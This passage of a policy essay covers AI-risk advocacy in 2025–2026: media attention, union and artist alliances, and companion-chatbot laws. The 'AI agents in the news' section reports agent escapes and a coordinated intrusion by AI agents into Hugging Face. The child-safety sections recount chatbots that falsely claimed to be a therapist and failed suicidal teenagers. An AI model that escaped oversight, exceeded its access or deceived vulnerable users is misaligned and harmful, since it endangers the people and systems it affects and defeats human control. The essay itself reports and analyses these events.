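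The letter also showed that its supporters are far from a majority at their companies. Zvi reproduces a count from the first evening, when about 10% of Anthropic's employees, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's had signed. Senior researchers signed at a higher rate, so these percentages understate the group's importance. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) reports that nearly a quarter of the first 1,134 signatories were anonymous, which suggests that some worried about the consequences of signing even though OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the letter.

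That support makes the letter a poor test of employees' leverage, since nobody had to defy an employer to sign it. Conflicts between staff and management are more informative. OpenAI employees' protests over Greg Brockman's political donations preceded his decision to drop a second gift, so staff may be able to reduce the money opposing regulation. They have less direct influence over Congress. Their best route to a binding law is probably to get their company to support a specific bill, or at least stop lobbying against it, but the 2026 letter did not name a bill.

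## Media attention to extinction risk and its effect on policy

Most people who heard about the scientists' letters heard about them from the news. The risk of extinction from AI became a prominent news story in spring 2023, again on a smaller scale in September 2025, and most prominently in summer and autumn 2026. Officials acted each time, though often in response to other events at the time. Research on earlier issues suggests that such attention fades before anyone solves the problem, and that it changes what people think about more than what they want done.

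### How attention rises and fades

The economist Anthony Downs (1972) described how public attention to a problem rises and falls in an "issue-attention cycle". At first, only some experts and interest groups worry about the problem. Then dramatic events alarm the public, and people feel confident that the government can fix things quickly. Gradually they realise how much money a solution would take and what groups that benefit from present arrangements would have to give up. Interest declines as people get discouraged or bored, or find the subject too threatening to think about, and a newer issue takes its place. But the agencies and programmes created during the alarm usually survive.

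Downs thought the cycle was typical of problems that hurt a minority, result from arrangements benefiting a majority or a powerful few, and aren't exciting enough to hold attention for long. Catastrophic AI risk only partly fits this description. Powerful companies profit from the present arrangements, but extinction would hurt everyone. However, loss of control over AI has hurt hardly anyone so far, so most people have nothing in their own lives to remind them of it once news coverage declines.

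Downs relied on his impressions, but Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, tested his idea on 2,071 changes in the organisation of the US federal government between 1933 and 1982, such as the creation or replacement of an agency. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade, which came during or just after the period of greatest public concern. In five areas that peaked in the 1940s or 1960s, activity was on average 66% higher after the peak decade than before. A reporting rule or testing agency created during a period of alarm about AI would therefore probably outlast the alarm. But data grouped by decade can't show whether a few weeks of alarm are enough to create one.

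The classic evidence that media coverage affects voters' priorities comes from the 1968 presidential campaign. For *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media*, McCombs and Shaw asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, which issues mattered most, and compared the answers with coverage in the voters' newspapers, magazines and television news. The correlation was 0.967. They quote Bernard Cohen's earlier view that the press often failed to tell people what to think but was "stunningly successful in telling its readers what to think about".

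The correlation is less impressive than it looks, because the voters had only about five main issues to rank. As McCombs and Shaw acknowledge, it also doesn't prove that coverage caused the voters' concerns. However, the media were unlikely to be following the concerns of Chapel Hill voters, because none of the coverage originated there.

American opinion on AI in 2026 fits the same pattern. Many more people named AI as a priority, but belief that it could get out of control hardly changed. *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication*, an experiment in the United States and the Netherlands, found that media items made people more aware of the danger but no more likely to support military involvement in AI development. That is an odd policy to ask about, and awareness might have more effect on support for a milder one.

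### Spring 2023

Within about ten weeks in 2023, the Future of Life Institute published its pause letter, Eliezer Yudkowsky called in *Time* for AI development to be shut down, Geoffrey Hinton left Google to warn about AI, and the Center for AI Safety released its one-sentence statement. On 8 June a search of the Nexis news database for AI and "existential risk" returned more than 2,000 articles.

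Extinction was still a small part of the news about AI. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) found that the number of articles about AI in the Swedish press rose sharply from January 2023, soon after the release of ChatGPT. Articles about short-term risks, such as racial bias in facial recognition, increased the most, while those about long-term risks increased modestly. Most articles made no argument about risk.

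Even so, by November the question of whether AI could end humanity had reached the White House, Downing Street and the European Parliament, according to *Big bang, low bar*. The table lists the main government actions in the year or so after each wave began. The record for 2026 ends in early December.

| Wave | Government action | Connection to the coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | US Senate hearings, from May 2023 | Timing only |
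| 2023 | Biden's executive order, October 2023 | Timing only |
| 2023 | British AI Safety Summit, November 2023 | Close: most sessions on risk concerned catastrophe |
| 2023 | EU AI Act, passed by the European Parliament in March 2024 | Weak: first proposed in 2021 |
| 2023 | California's SB 1047, introduced February 2024 | Indirect: an affiliate of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored it |
| 2025 | California's SB 53, signed September 2025 | Very unlikely: the legislature had already passed it |
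| 2025 | US Senate bill on AI risk evaluation, September 2025 | Timing only |
| 2025 | New York's RAISE Act, signed December 2025 | Very unlikely: the legislature had already passed it |
| 2025 | Trump's order against state AI laws, December 2025 | None apparent |
| 2026 | Sanders and Casar's bill to ban superintelligence, September | Plausible: followed the hacking incidents and a meeting with the 2025 book's authors |
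| 2026 | White House accord with six companies, September | Plausible, but voluntary |
| 2026 | New York City Council hearing, October | Direct: a witness had started the September coverage |
| 2026 | British clause on AI in a cyber security bill, October | Close, but to the hacking incidents rather than the warnings |

Of the policy responses, the British summit is the most likely to have resulted from the 2023 wave of media attention. The government announced it a week after the one-sentence statement on extinction risk, and three of the summit's four sessions on risk covered subjects related to catastrophe. The summit led to a non-binding international declaration.

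Critics of the coverage also think it was influential. Techdirt's *2023* calls that year one of "AI panic" and says that extreme proposals for regulation followed the talk of extinction. Opponents of these proposals have as much reason as organisers to exaggerate the coverage's influence, since they want the proposals to look like products of hysteria.

### A book in 2025

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on 16 September 2025. The book, whose title summarized its argument, was a more concentrated attempt to reach the public than any letter. Soares doesn't seem to think it reached most people. A year later, during the much larger wave of attention in 2026, he said that his message "never broke containment until now", according to Hindustan Times' *America's great AI freakout has begun*. The filmmaker Daniel Roher had also expected a bigger impact from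 the documentary about AI risk that he released in March 2026.

The book can't have put the California and New York laws on the agenda, because both bills had passed before it came out. At most it may have made the governors slightly more willing to sign. The strongest case for its influence is Bernie Sanders. Transformer reports that he met both authors at their institute's offices in February 2026, and he proposed banning superintelligence that September. The book probably helped them get the meeting, but an hour or two with a senator is closer to ordinary lobbying than to media influence.

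Some supporters blame AI safety researchers for wasting the publicity by adding caveats to the book's claim. The caveats may have weakened the message, but researchers who didn't believe that everyone would die could hardly have claimed it without risking the credibility that makes their warnings useful.

### AI agents in the news

The 2026 wave of media attention began in July, when OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. Other companies then reported incidents of their own. By the end of September, companies had disclosed 13 escapes by AI agents, according to OhmyNews' *AI 인류 장악 확률 33%"... 이조차 낙관적이라는 연구원의 증언*: five at OpenAI, four at Anthropic, three at Google and one at Meta. There may have been more, because this count includes only incidents that the companies chose to reveal. The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* reports that security researchers attributed intrusions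 at more than two dozen other sites to OpenAI's agents.

The story drew more attention in late August, when outside investigators described how about 1,200 agents had coordinated the Hugging Face attack. It drew much more on 8 September, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning about extinction. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reported that week that the debate had caught the attention of many non-experts. Two parents questioned Representative Josh Gottheimer about AI at his daughter's field hockey game, and a pastor in Miami took questions about it at a Bible study. Later that month CBS News' *Will artificial intelligence really kill us all?* (2026) brought the subject to a Sunday-morning television audience.

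Congress became alarmed but did little. On 9 September, Common Dreams' *'This Is an Emergency'* (2026) reported criticism of lawmakers for ignoring the warnings. Two days later, Solender's *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (2026) quoted a House Democrat who wanted to "act with urgency". Sanger and Volz's *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers* then found "almost no substantive response" in Washington. These reports are compatible, since individual members can panic while committees and party leaders do nothing.

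President Trump, asked that week whether he had concerns about extinction, said he had none and that he worried about losing to China. In Downs's account, the public discovers the drawbacks of a solution gradually. Here the president named one within days of the peak, so advocates probably can't count on a long period of enthusiasm before they face counterarguments.

### Whether events change more than warnings

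Political scientists distinguish gradual changes in a problem from focusing events. *Policy Streams and “Windows” of Opportunity* quotes a definition of focusing events as "sudden and rare events that spark intense media and public attention", either because of their size or because of the harm they reveal. The hacks fit this definition better than any open letter does. Legislators could also cite them without depending on a forecast, as both Gottheimer and the British House of Lords did. At the New York hearing, Coxon himself relied on the Hugging Face attack, which he said would have been a federal felony if a person had done it.

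However, the surge in September followed Coxon's warning, more than six weeks after OpenAI's first disclosure. This delay suggests that the incidents alone were not enough, and the weaker response to the book and the documentary suggests the same about warnings. The likeliest explanation is that the incidents made Coxon's warning believable and the warning helped people understand what the incidents might mean. That is a guess from very few cases, and Coxon's warning may have drawn more attention than the book and the documentary partly because Coxon had worked at both leading companies.

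Unlike a book's publication, incidents can also recur, and each new one could bring the subject back before interest has disappeared. But they help the case for reporting rules more than the case for a ban on superintelligence, because a legislator can reasonably argue that better security would have stopped a break-in.

### Having a bill ready

Bills that are already drafted have an advantage because public attention fades. Suppose attention halves every six weeks, and a bill needs twelve weeks to get from introduction to a vote. If the sponsor introduces it at the peak, a quarter of the attention remains when legislators vote. If the sponsor must first spend twelve weeks drafting the bill, only a sixteenth remains. Real attention doesn't fall this smoothly. Drafting time is one of the few parts of the delay that advocates control.

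The political scientist John Kingdon used the term "policy window" for the short period in which a recognised problem, a workable solution and favourable politics come together. Britain had such a window in October 2026, because a cyber security bill was already in Parliament and the government could add a clause to it. In Washington, dozens of bills also offered solutions, but the politics were unfavourable. Finished legislative text is therefore most useful when it can be added to a bill that is already moving through the legislature, such as the annual defence authorisation act.

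Peters and Hogwood report that governments often replace the organisations they create, which gives some reason to think that flaws in a hurried law can be fixed later. In commerce and labour policy, replacements and reorganisations rose from 38% of organisational changes in the 1930s to 76% in the 1940s. Once an agency exists, its staff and clients have an interest in the subject, and advocates no longer have to convince legislators that it is the government's business. Strengthening a weak reporting law may therefore be easier than passing a new one, though the companies covered by the weak law will also be organised by then and could use the next revision to weaken it further.

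### Whether extinction stories distract from present harms

In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (September 2026), Lennard revived a criticism that was common in 2023. She argued that presenting AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption means asking people to ignore data centres and AI weapons while technology executives get rich. If she is right, extinction coverage could drive away advocates' allies who work on those problems.

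Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about extinction risk draws individual readers' attention away from present harms. Between February and June 2024 they ran three preregistered experiments with 10,800 participants, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. Each treatment group saw five headlines with short introductions on one topic, either extinction, present harms or benefits, and a control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing style would not affect the answers.

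The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. They did not reliably lower concern about present harms, which rose by 0.18 points in the first study. The best evidence that the headlines distract from present harms comes from the second study, where participants rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This result just missed the usual threshold for significance after correction for the large number of hypotheses (p = 0.051), and it did not reappear in the larger third study.

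Months of coverage might affect readers differently from five headlines. Governments could also be distracted even if readers are not. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible. The evidence from 2023 is mixed. When the British summit discussed risk, it focused mostly on catastrophe, but Biden's executive order, which was more consequential, also dealt with discrimination, fraud, privacy and jobs.

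### Online creators

Advocates can also reach the public directly. The Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme co-founded by Akshyae Singh, helps creators explain AI safety on YouTube, TikTok and Instagram. Singh told Transformer that his parents can follow the argument and that specialists often make it unintelligible. AI in Context, a YouTube channel run by the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, has had millions of views. Other people spread the message unpaid. Patrece Lucas, a counsellor in Detroit, texted a clip of Coxon's CNN interview to her group chats. A few friends agreed with her, and others, she said, "think I'm the weird friend".

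Some people in the movement complain that the videos rarely end by asking viewers to take political action. They say AI in Context tries to turn viewers into newsletter subscribers instead. Another programme, PDKU, recruited dozens of creators, let them decide whether to post about AI, and judged its success by views per dollar.

The criticism matters because a video's viewers are spread across many legislators' districts. Suppose a video gets a million American views and one viewer in a thousand emails Congress. Those 1,000 emails come to fewer than two for each of the 535 members. If viewers in the right districts were instead asked to write to a 40-member committee about a bill the committee was considering, and sent the same number of emails, each member would receive an average of 25. The actual number would probably be smaller, since few viewers live in any given district. In the New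 Hampshire experiment, an average of three emails per legislator was enough to change votes.

The newsletters have some value because creators can't ask viewers to support a bill before it exists, but subscribers can be contacted once it does. But the list also has to be used, and the 10,000 emails from ControlAI's subscribers in Britain gained very few signatures. Telling creators exactly what to request might also make their videos less convincing to the audiences who trust them.

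### The attack on Sam Altman's house

Attention can also reach people who respond with violence. Early on 10 April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco house of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside the company's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in, and reportedly found a document listing other AI executives' home addresses. He had written online about extinction from AI, and over about two years had reportedly posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public chat group. (Police arrested two other people for shooting at the house within the next two days, but they reportedly had no connection to him.)

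PauseAI said that it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence". Many people outside the movement were less troubled, and some praised the attacker on social media under their own names. Transformer attributes these reactions more to anger at billionaires than to fear of superintelligence. Such approval is a liability for an organisation that needs legislators' trust, because opponents can use it to portray every campaigner as a potential extremist.

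The Center for AI Safety hired the broadcaster John Sherman to lead its public engagement, then parted with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he said the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn the labs down. Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut the labs down.

One attack can't show that warnings about extinction make violence more likely. Transformer points out that decades of climate warnings did not lead to the attacks on oil executives that such a theory would predict, and suggests that political organising gives angry people something better to do. The second idea seems plausible, but the suspect had already found an organised group and posted in its chat for two years. Campaigners who tell people that everyone may soon die can't control how each listener will react, but they can condemn violence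 before it happens, watch their own forums for threats, and give frightened people a lawful task that seems equal to the danger.

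## Alliances with unions and artists

News coverage can make millions of people worry about AI for a few weeks, but few of them will know what to do about it. Unions have members, paid staff and political money even when AI is out of the news. Artists have fame, and they own some of the material that AI companies want for training. Both groups have won binding rules on AI since 2023, almost all about their own work, but they have supported rules on catastrophic risk much less often.

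### What they bring

The AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, represents nearly 15 million workers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AFL-CIO President Calls AI 'Single Biggest Threat to Working People'* (2026). That averages about 34,000 per House district, though some districts have far more than others. The federation's president, Liz Shuler, said in Mueller's *AFL-CIO skeptical of government AI stake* that its local labour councils would send members to lobby their state legislatures, as they had in Massachusetts, Illinois and New York. Besides showing a legislator that voters like a bill, as a poll can, a union can bring some of those voters to her office on the day of the hearing and refuse to endorse her if she votes against the bill.

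Unions can also appeal to what members see at work. In an AFL-CIO survey of more than 1,200 workers, 94% said employers should tell them if AI is monitoring them, but only 7% said theirs had done so. People are more likely to act on a complaint like this than on a general worry about technology.

Unions, like other lobbyists, give legislators ready-made positions. In 2026, Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, and Representative Brian Fitzpatrick, a Republican, asked the White House to follow AI principles that the AFL-CIO had published the previous October, according to FedScoop's *Federal AI policy needs labor-centric approach, lawmakers tell White House*.

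Unions can win rules on AI through strikes and contracts, without going through a legislature. The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, struck for 118 days in 2023. Its new contract required studios to get a performer's consent before making a digital replica and to pay for using it, but left the use of past performances as training data largely unsettled. But a contract binds only the companies that sign it. Actors could bargain with studios because they could stop filming, whereas few of the people who train frontier models belong to a union.

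Artists can put pressure on AI developers by suing them for copyright infringement. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate sites. That is more than twenty times what Public First spent on the 2026 elections. Artists also work in industries that matter to particular places, such as country music in Nashville, so Republicans who might ignore a union may listen to them.

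### How far the demands overlap

| Group | Who would have to obey | Main demands |
|---|---|---|
| Unions | Employers | A human decision before anyone is fired, limits on surveillance, notice of layoffs caused by AI, bargaining over new systems |
| Artists | Studios, online platforms and AI developers | Consent and pay for digital replicas and training data |
| Catastrophic-risk advocates | Frontier developers | Safety plans, audits, incident reporting and emergency powers, or a pause |

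All three groups want companies to disclose more and states to be free to regulate. Unions and catastrophic-risk advocates also both talk about keeping humans in control, but unions mean that a manager checks an algorithm's recommendation before firing someone, while the advocates worry that nobody will be able to stop a highly capable system. A frontier developer could obey every workplace rule the unions want and still lose control of a model.

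### Defending state laws

The groups have worked together best against preemption. In 2025 the AFL-CIO wrote to the House to oppose a proposed ban on enforcing state AI laws (AFL-CIO's *Letter Opposing Legislation that Would Ban State Regulation on AI*). In June teachers', actors' and musicians' unions, among many others, signed a joint letter to the Senate (AFL-CIO, 2025). When senators proposed shortening the ban from ten years to five, the federation called the new version "dangerously worse" than the original (AFL-CIO). Shuler (2025) objected again in November, when supporters of preemption tried to add it to the annual defence bill. The Teamsters, who do not belong to the AFL-CIO and have courted Republicans, also opposed the ban, which threatened the state laws they want on driverless trucks.

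The unions were mainly defending laws on their own issues. The June letter lists worker surveillance, algorithmic firing, price and wage manipulation, and deepfakes, but not mass death or loss of control. The ban would also have covered state laws on frontier developers, so the unions helped protect those laws whether or not they cared about them.

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The presidents of the teachers' and flight attendants' unions replied "Hard no" (AFT's *Union Leaders Urge Congress to Reject the Great American AI Act*). According to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026), the draft would have overridden state laws related to AI *development* for three years. Read literally, the draft would threaten California's and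 New York's rules for frontier developers more than any rule about firing workers. The unions opposed it anyway, arguing that it put the industry ahead of workers.

This part of the alliance would be easy to split. The June 2025 letter said the ban's exceptions were too narrow to save any real safeguards. If a later bill clearly exempted workplace and likeness laws, unions and artists would have much less reason to fight it, and the advocates might have to defend laws on frontier AI without them.

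Advocates have also supported the unions' own requests. In April 2026 a labour-led coalition asked Congress for minimum federal rules that would leave stricter state laws in place, with "a core focus on workers' rights and livelihoods". Americans for Responsible Innovation and Encode signed the letter, and the Future of Life Institute joined later (Economic Policy Institute, *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers*, 2026). None of the letter's requests was specific to catastrophic risk. The advocates may have gained some goodwill, since Shuler and the teachers' union president were both listed as speakers at a Future of Life Institute assembly in Washington that September (Common Dreams, *'End the AI Arms Race,' Casar Says at Pro-Human Assembly*, 2026).

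### California's "No Robo Bosses" bills

Unions have had their clearest legislative success in California, but it took two attempts. In September 2025 the legislature passed SB 7, the "No Robo Bosses Act", which would have required a human to review an algorithm's decision to discipline or fire someone. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 13 October. He called its restrictions "overly broad" and objected that businesses would have to give notice of "even the most innocuous tools", as Elletson (2025) reported in *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*. He also wanted to see how well the state's forthcoming privacy regulations worked first.

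The bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, introduced another bill in 2026, SB 947, which the California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored. It passed the Assembly by 53 votes to 14 and the Senate by 28 to 10, according to McNerney's office. Newsom signed it on 30 September (CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks*). From July 2027, an employer that relies primarily on an automated system to discipline or fire an employee must have a person corroborate the decision with supporting information, and must tell the employee.

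This law is narrower than the vetoed bill, SB 7, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026). SB 7 would also have covered hiring, promotion and job assignments, protected independent contractors, and in most cases required notice before an employer used a system. Newsom signed two related bills. One bans AI surveillance meant to detect employees' emotions, and the other requires employers to say in layoff notices when automation is the cause. Another surveillance bill shrank further. It started as a broad restriction in 2025 but covered only workplace bathrooms by the time it reached the governor, according to California Employment Law Report's *2027's Potential New Employment Laws Are Sitting on Governor Newsom's Desk* (2026).

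None of these bills regulates frontier developers, and whether they became law has had little connection to the outcome of the safety bills. Newsom vetoed SB 7 two weeks after signing SB 53, the state's frontier safety law. In September 2024 he had done the reverse, signing two bills that protected performers from unauthorised digital replicas and then, less than two weeks later, vetoing the safety bill SB 1047, which SAG-AFTRA had endorsed. Performers' influence over rules on replicas evidently did not extend to rules on catastrophic risk.

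Unions in other states are trying to follow California. *Labor Leaders ‘Call On State Governments To Protect Workers From AI’* (National AFL-CIO News, 2026) reports that labour leaders from Iowa and Nevada joined Shuler in Sacramento in February to campaign for state laws. This network would help advocates if unions agreed to use it for frontier bills too.

### Voices, likenesses and licences

Tennessee passed its ELVIS Act in March 2024 with no votes against it. The law added a person's voice to the state's existing protection for names and likenesses. It also covers anyone who distributes software whose main purpose is to make unauthorised replicas. The act does not deal with catastrophic risk, but it meant that a conservative state had regulated developers of one kind of AI product, and Tennessee politicians later had a law of their own to defend against the 2025 moratorium.

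The federal NO FAKES bill would create a similar right nationwide. Senators from both parties introduced it in 2024 and again in 2025. OpenAI and YouTube endorsed the second version, which suggests it would not burden them much. The bill would also override some state laws on replicas, so artists who oppose preemption in general may accept it in their own field if the federal right is strong enough.

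Copyright disputes can also end in agreements that let AI development continue. In October 2025 Universal Music settled its lawsuit against Udio, an AI music company, and agreed to license recordings for a new service. Anthropic's payment to authors compensated them for pirated copies but didn't stop the company from training on books it had bought. Once developers start paying for material, its owners have a financial interest in more training. The owners are often record companies or publishers, so a musician who wants to stop AI training may have no say in the deal.

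Licensing artists' work does not make a model safer, and it could help the largest developers, because they can afford it and smaller competitors may not be able to. Artists are therefore likely to be better allies on disclosure of training data than on a pause, and the alliance may weaken as more of them get paid.

### Jobs in construction and deals over bills

Unions disagree about data centres, because construction unions want the jobs. Shuler told Mueller that delegates had debated this at the AFL-CIO's convention and agreed on conditions: developers should win community support, pay their fair share, take care with water and electricity, and employ union labour. She said she would not support a moratorium on data centres, which Senator Sanders, usually an ally of unions, has proposed.

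A pause on frontier AI would probably cause the same disagreement, since companies that stopped training larger models would need fewer new data centres. But safety plans and audits would threaten few construction jobs, and the painters' and elevator constructors' unions signed the June 2025 letter against preemption. Construction unions can therefore be allies on some questions and opponents on others.

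The alliance also has a political drawback. Rob Atkinson, who leads a technology trade group, accused the AFL-CIO of "a Luddite-inspired campaign against a critical new technology" in a statement quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). Advocates who campaign beside unions will face the same charge, and legislators may treat a warning about extinction as an argument about jobs.

Even a willing ally may give up the safety section of a shared bill to help its own section pass. Suppose a bill with a workplace section and a frontier safety section has a 40% chance of passing, which rises to 70% if the sponsor cuts the safety section. A union values the workplace section at 10 points and the safety section at *v* points. It can expect 0.4 × (10 + *v*) points from the full bill and 0.7 × 10 = 7 from the shorter one. It should therefore defend the safety section only if *v* is more than 7.5,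 and few unions care three-quarters as much about frontier safety as about their members' jobs.

The calculation changes if the bill needs the advocates' help. Suppose they would withdraw their money and Republican contacts if the safety section were cut, leaving the shorter bill with only a 45% chance of passing. The union could then expect 4.5 points from the shorter bill, and should defend the safety section if *v* is more than 1.25. An alliance of this kind lasts longer when each side contributes something the other needs.

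AI safety advocates, unions and artists could combine their resources, as phone companies and consumer groups did in the tax campaign that Leech and colleagues studied, though here the advocates may be the ones with the money. The advocates have Public First's funds and well-known scientists, unions have members and local staff, and artists have fame and access to some Republicans. The three groups combined these resources in the preemption fights but mostly haven't done so on new laws. The "No Robo Bosses" bill passed because of union support, with no obvious need for the advocates, and SAG-AFTRA's endorsement wasn't enough to save SB 1047.

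### A teachers' union and a pause

The American Federation of Teachers (AFT), which has 1.8 million members, has moved closest to the advocates' position. In summer 2025 it wanted a "seat at the table" with technology companies (Sparks 2026), and it launched a training academy with money from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. By the following May its president, Randi Weingarten, wanted strict limits on students' use of AI. On 18 July 2026 the union adopted a resolution, *Preparing for the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. The resolution called for bargaining rights over workplace AI, a tax on technology companies, environmental limits on data centres and a ban on companion chatbots for children under 16, but it made no demand about loss of control over AI.

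Later that month the public learned that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. In September Weingarten wrote that warnings of AI agents wiping out humanity were "no longer the stuff of science fiction", according to VitalLaw's *AFT president says ‘AI safety must be the priority’*. On 1 December, in *We Must Keep Humans in Control*, Weingarten (2026) called for frontier systems that pose potentially catastrophic risks to be paused immediately until independently verified safeguards are in place. She also wanted to prohibit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their own abilities without meaningful human oversight. Her position is close to the Sanders and Casar bill.

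Part of her case is still based on her members' interests. In September the AFT asked the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, to investigate the AI industry's debts, because a crash could damage members' pensions. That risk gives the union a reason to want the industry to grow more slowly, even if it doubts the warnings about extinction.

The union also has a possible conflict of interest, because Microsoft helps fund its academy. In September the union announced a safety and privacy standard for schools, negotiated with Microsoft (AFT, 2026). The company agreed not to train AI on students' or teachers' data, with narrow exceptions for safety and security, according to Common Dreams' *As Congress Fails to Take Action on AI*. The World Socialist Web Site's *AFT President Weingarten’s AI “safety standard” is a corporatist pact with Microsoft* (2026) objects that the union made this deal with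 one of its academy's funders. The site is generally hostile to union leaders, but the concern is fair. Still, the funding did not stop Weingarten from demanding a pause that would affect all three of the academy's backers.

The Microsoft deal may also be a useful precedent. Weingarten argues that frontier developers should make binding, independently verified commitments, as the union's standard already requires of companies that want to sell AI to schools. Independent verification resembles the outside audits that advocates want, and a union that has negotiated such terms can describe them to legislators from experience.

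So far the AFT's support for a pause consists mainly of a statement by its president. It would have more influence if the union sent members to the hearings on a frontier AI bill, or withheld an endorsement from a legislator who voted against it.

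## Alliances with parents and child-safety groups

Companion chatbots simulate a friend, a partner or even a therapist. The teachers' union called for a ban on them for children months before its president called for a pause on frontier AI. Legislators have had similar priorities. Within a year, California passed two laws on companion chatbots, and a US Senate committee voted unanimously to keep them from minors.

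People who campaign for child-safety laws have several advantages over people who warn of catastrophe. The harm has already happened, so legislators don't have to believe a forecast. The victims can be named, and their parents are often willing to testify. Parents can also sue, and their lawsuits bring out chat records that legislators can read, whereas nobody can sue over a catastrophe that hasn't happened. Child safety also appeals to both parties. When Governor Newsom signed a package of child-safety bills in California in September 2026, Democratic and Republican politicians at the ceremony spoke about their own children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026).

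### From a lawsuit to a statute

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Orlando, Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. He had become attached to a Character.AI chatbot that played a *Game of Thrones* character. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, and the press was covering the case by October (The Western Journal's *Congress Moves to Protect Children from the Dangers of AI Chatbots*). She later told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the chatbot had sexually groomed her son and falsely claimed to be a licensed psychotherapist. She said it did not direct him to help when he mentioned suicide (Fox News' *Hawley champions GUARD Act*).

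Her case also reached California, where the official analysis of AB 1064, one of two chatbot bills the legislature passed in 2025, recounts it in detail. In his message vetoing that bill, Newsom wrote that people had reported "a handful of disturbing instances" of harmful conversations with chatbots, and gave these as his reason for signing the other bill, SB 243 (California Legislature's *Governor's Veto* (2025)). This is better evidence of influence than there is for any of the scientists' letters, because the governor himself linked the reported incidents to his decision. But he named no victims, and by then a second case was in the news. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, had died by suicide in 2025, and his parents were suing OpenAI over ChatGPT's part in his death.

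SB 243 was signed less than twenty months after Setzer's death. Besides making legislators sympathetic, parents gave them specific behaviour to prohibit, which forecasts of catastrophe rarely do. Garcia described a chatbot that posed as a therapist, and the federal bill that followed would forbid this. Raine's father told Congress that ChatGPT had insisted it knew his son better than anyone else did, and California's 2026 law requires companies to try to prevent chatbots from claiming a special understanding of a child.

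### Two California bills

SB 243 and AB 1064 dealt with the same products but required very different things.

| | SB 243 | AB 1064 |
|---|---|---|
| Author | Senator Steve Padilla | Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan |
| Main requirement | Tell users they are talking to AI when they might think otherwise, and have a procedure for responding to suicidal users | Keep companion chatbots from under-18s unless they are "not foreseeably capable" of listed harms |
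| Further provisions | Break reminders and limits on sexual content for known minors, annual reports to the state | The listed harms include encouraging self-harm, sexual conversations, unsupervised therapy and excessive flattery |
| Main supporters at the end | Two technology trade groups | Common Sense Media, the state attorney general |
| Main opponents at the end | TechNet and the American Innovators Network | TechNet and most other technology trade groups |
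| Result, October 2025 | Signed | Vetoed |

A company could comply with SB 243 by following the required procedures, even if its chatbot sometimes said something harmful. AB 1064 set a standard for the product itself. Developers can't fully predict what a general-purpose chatbot will say, so few could have been confident of meeting that standard. A law that required developers to show that a frontier model could not cause a catastrophe would raise the same difficulty.

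Both bills had already been narrowed. An earlier version of SB 243 required regular independent audits and a count of how often chatbots detected suicidal thoughts, according to a California Legislature analysis. The final law has no audits and requires companies to count only their referrals to crisis services, according to Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025). AB 1064 originally required developers to classify their systems by how much they could harm children, according to Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025).

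Campaigners and industry partly swapped sides on SB 243. *Newsom Sides with Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff* (Lima-Strong, 2025) reports that Common Sense Media, a child-safety group, withdrew its support shortly before the final vote because it thought negotiators had weakened the bill. Two trade groups, the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and the Chamber of Progress, came to favour SB 243 as an alternative to AB 1064.

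In a letter asking for a veto of AB 1064, CCIA (2025) and its allies objected to vague definitions, limits on teenagers' right to receive information, and the right of individuals to sue. SB 243 also lets injured people sue, so that right can't by itself have been the decisive objection. How easily a company could break the law probably mattered more. The opponents gave the example of a seven-year-old who asks about Santa Claus, since AB 1064 treated it as harmful to put a child's beliefs ahead of the facts. Their financial argument was weaker. They said that in the worst case the bill could cost the state between $2.7 billion and $40 billion a year in tax revenue, but this assumes that California would miss out on most of AI's economic benefits because of a law on children's chatbots.

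Newsom accepted the main objection to AB 1064, writing that it might "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of AI. Padilla and Bauer-Kahan had supported each other's bills and hoped he would sign both. Instead, signing the milder bill allowed him to veto AB 1064 and still say he had acted. Advocates of strict frontier laws face the same risk whenever a weaker bill reaches the governor at the same time.

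### A ballot measure and Adam's Law

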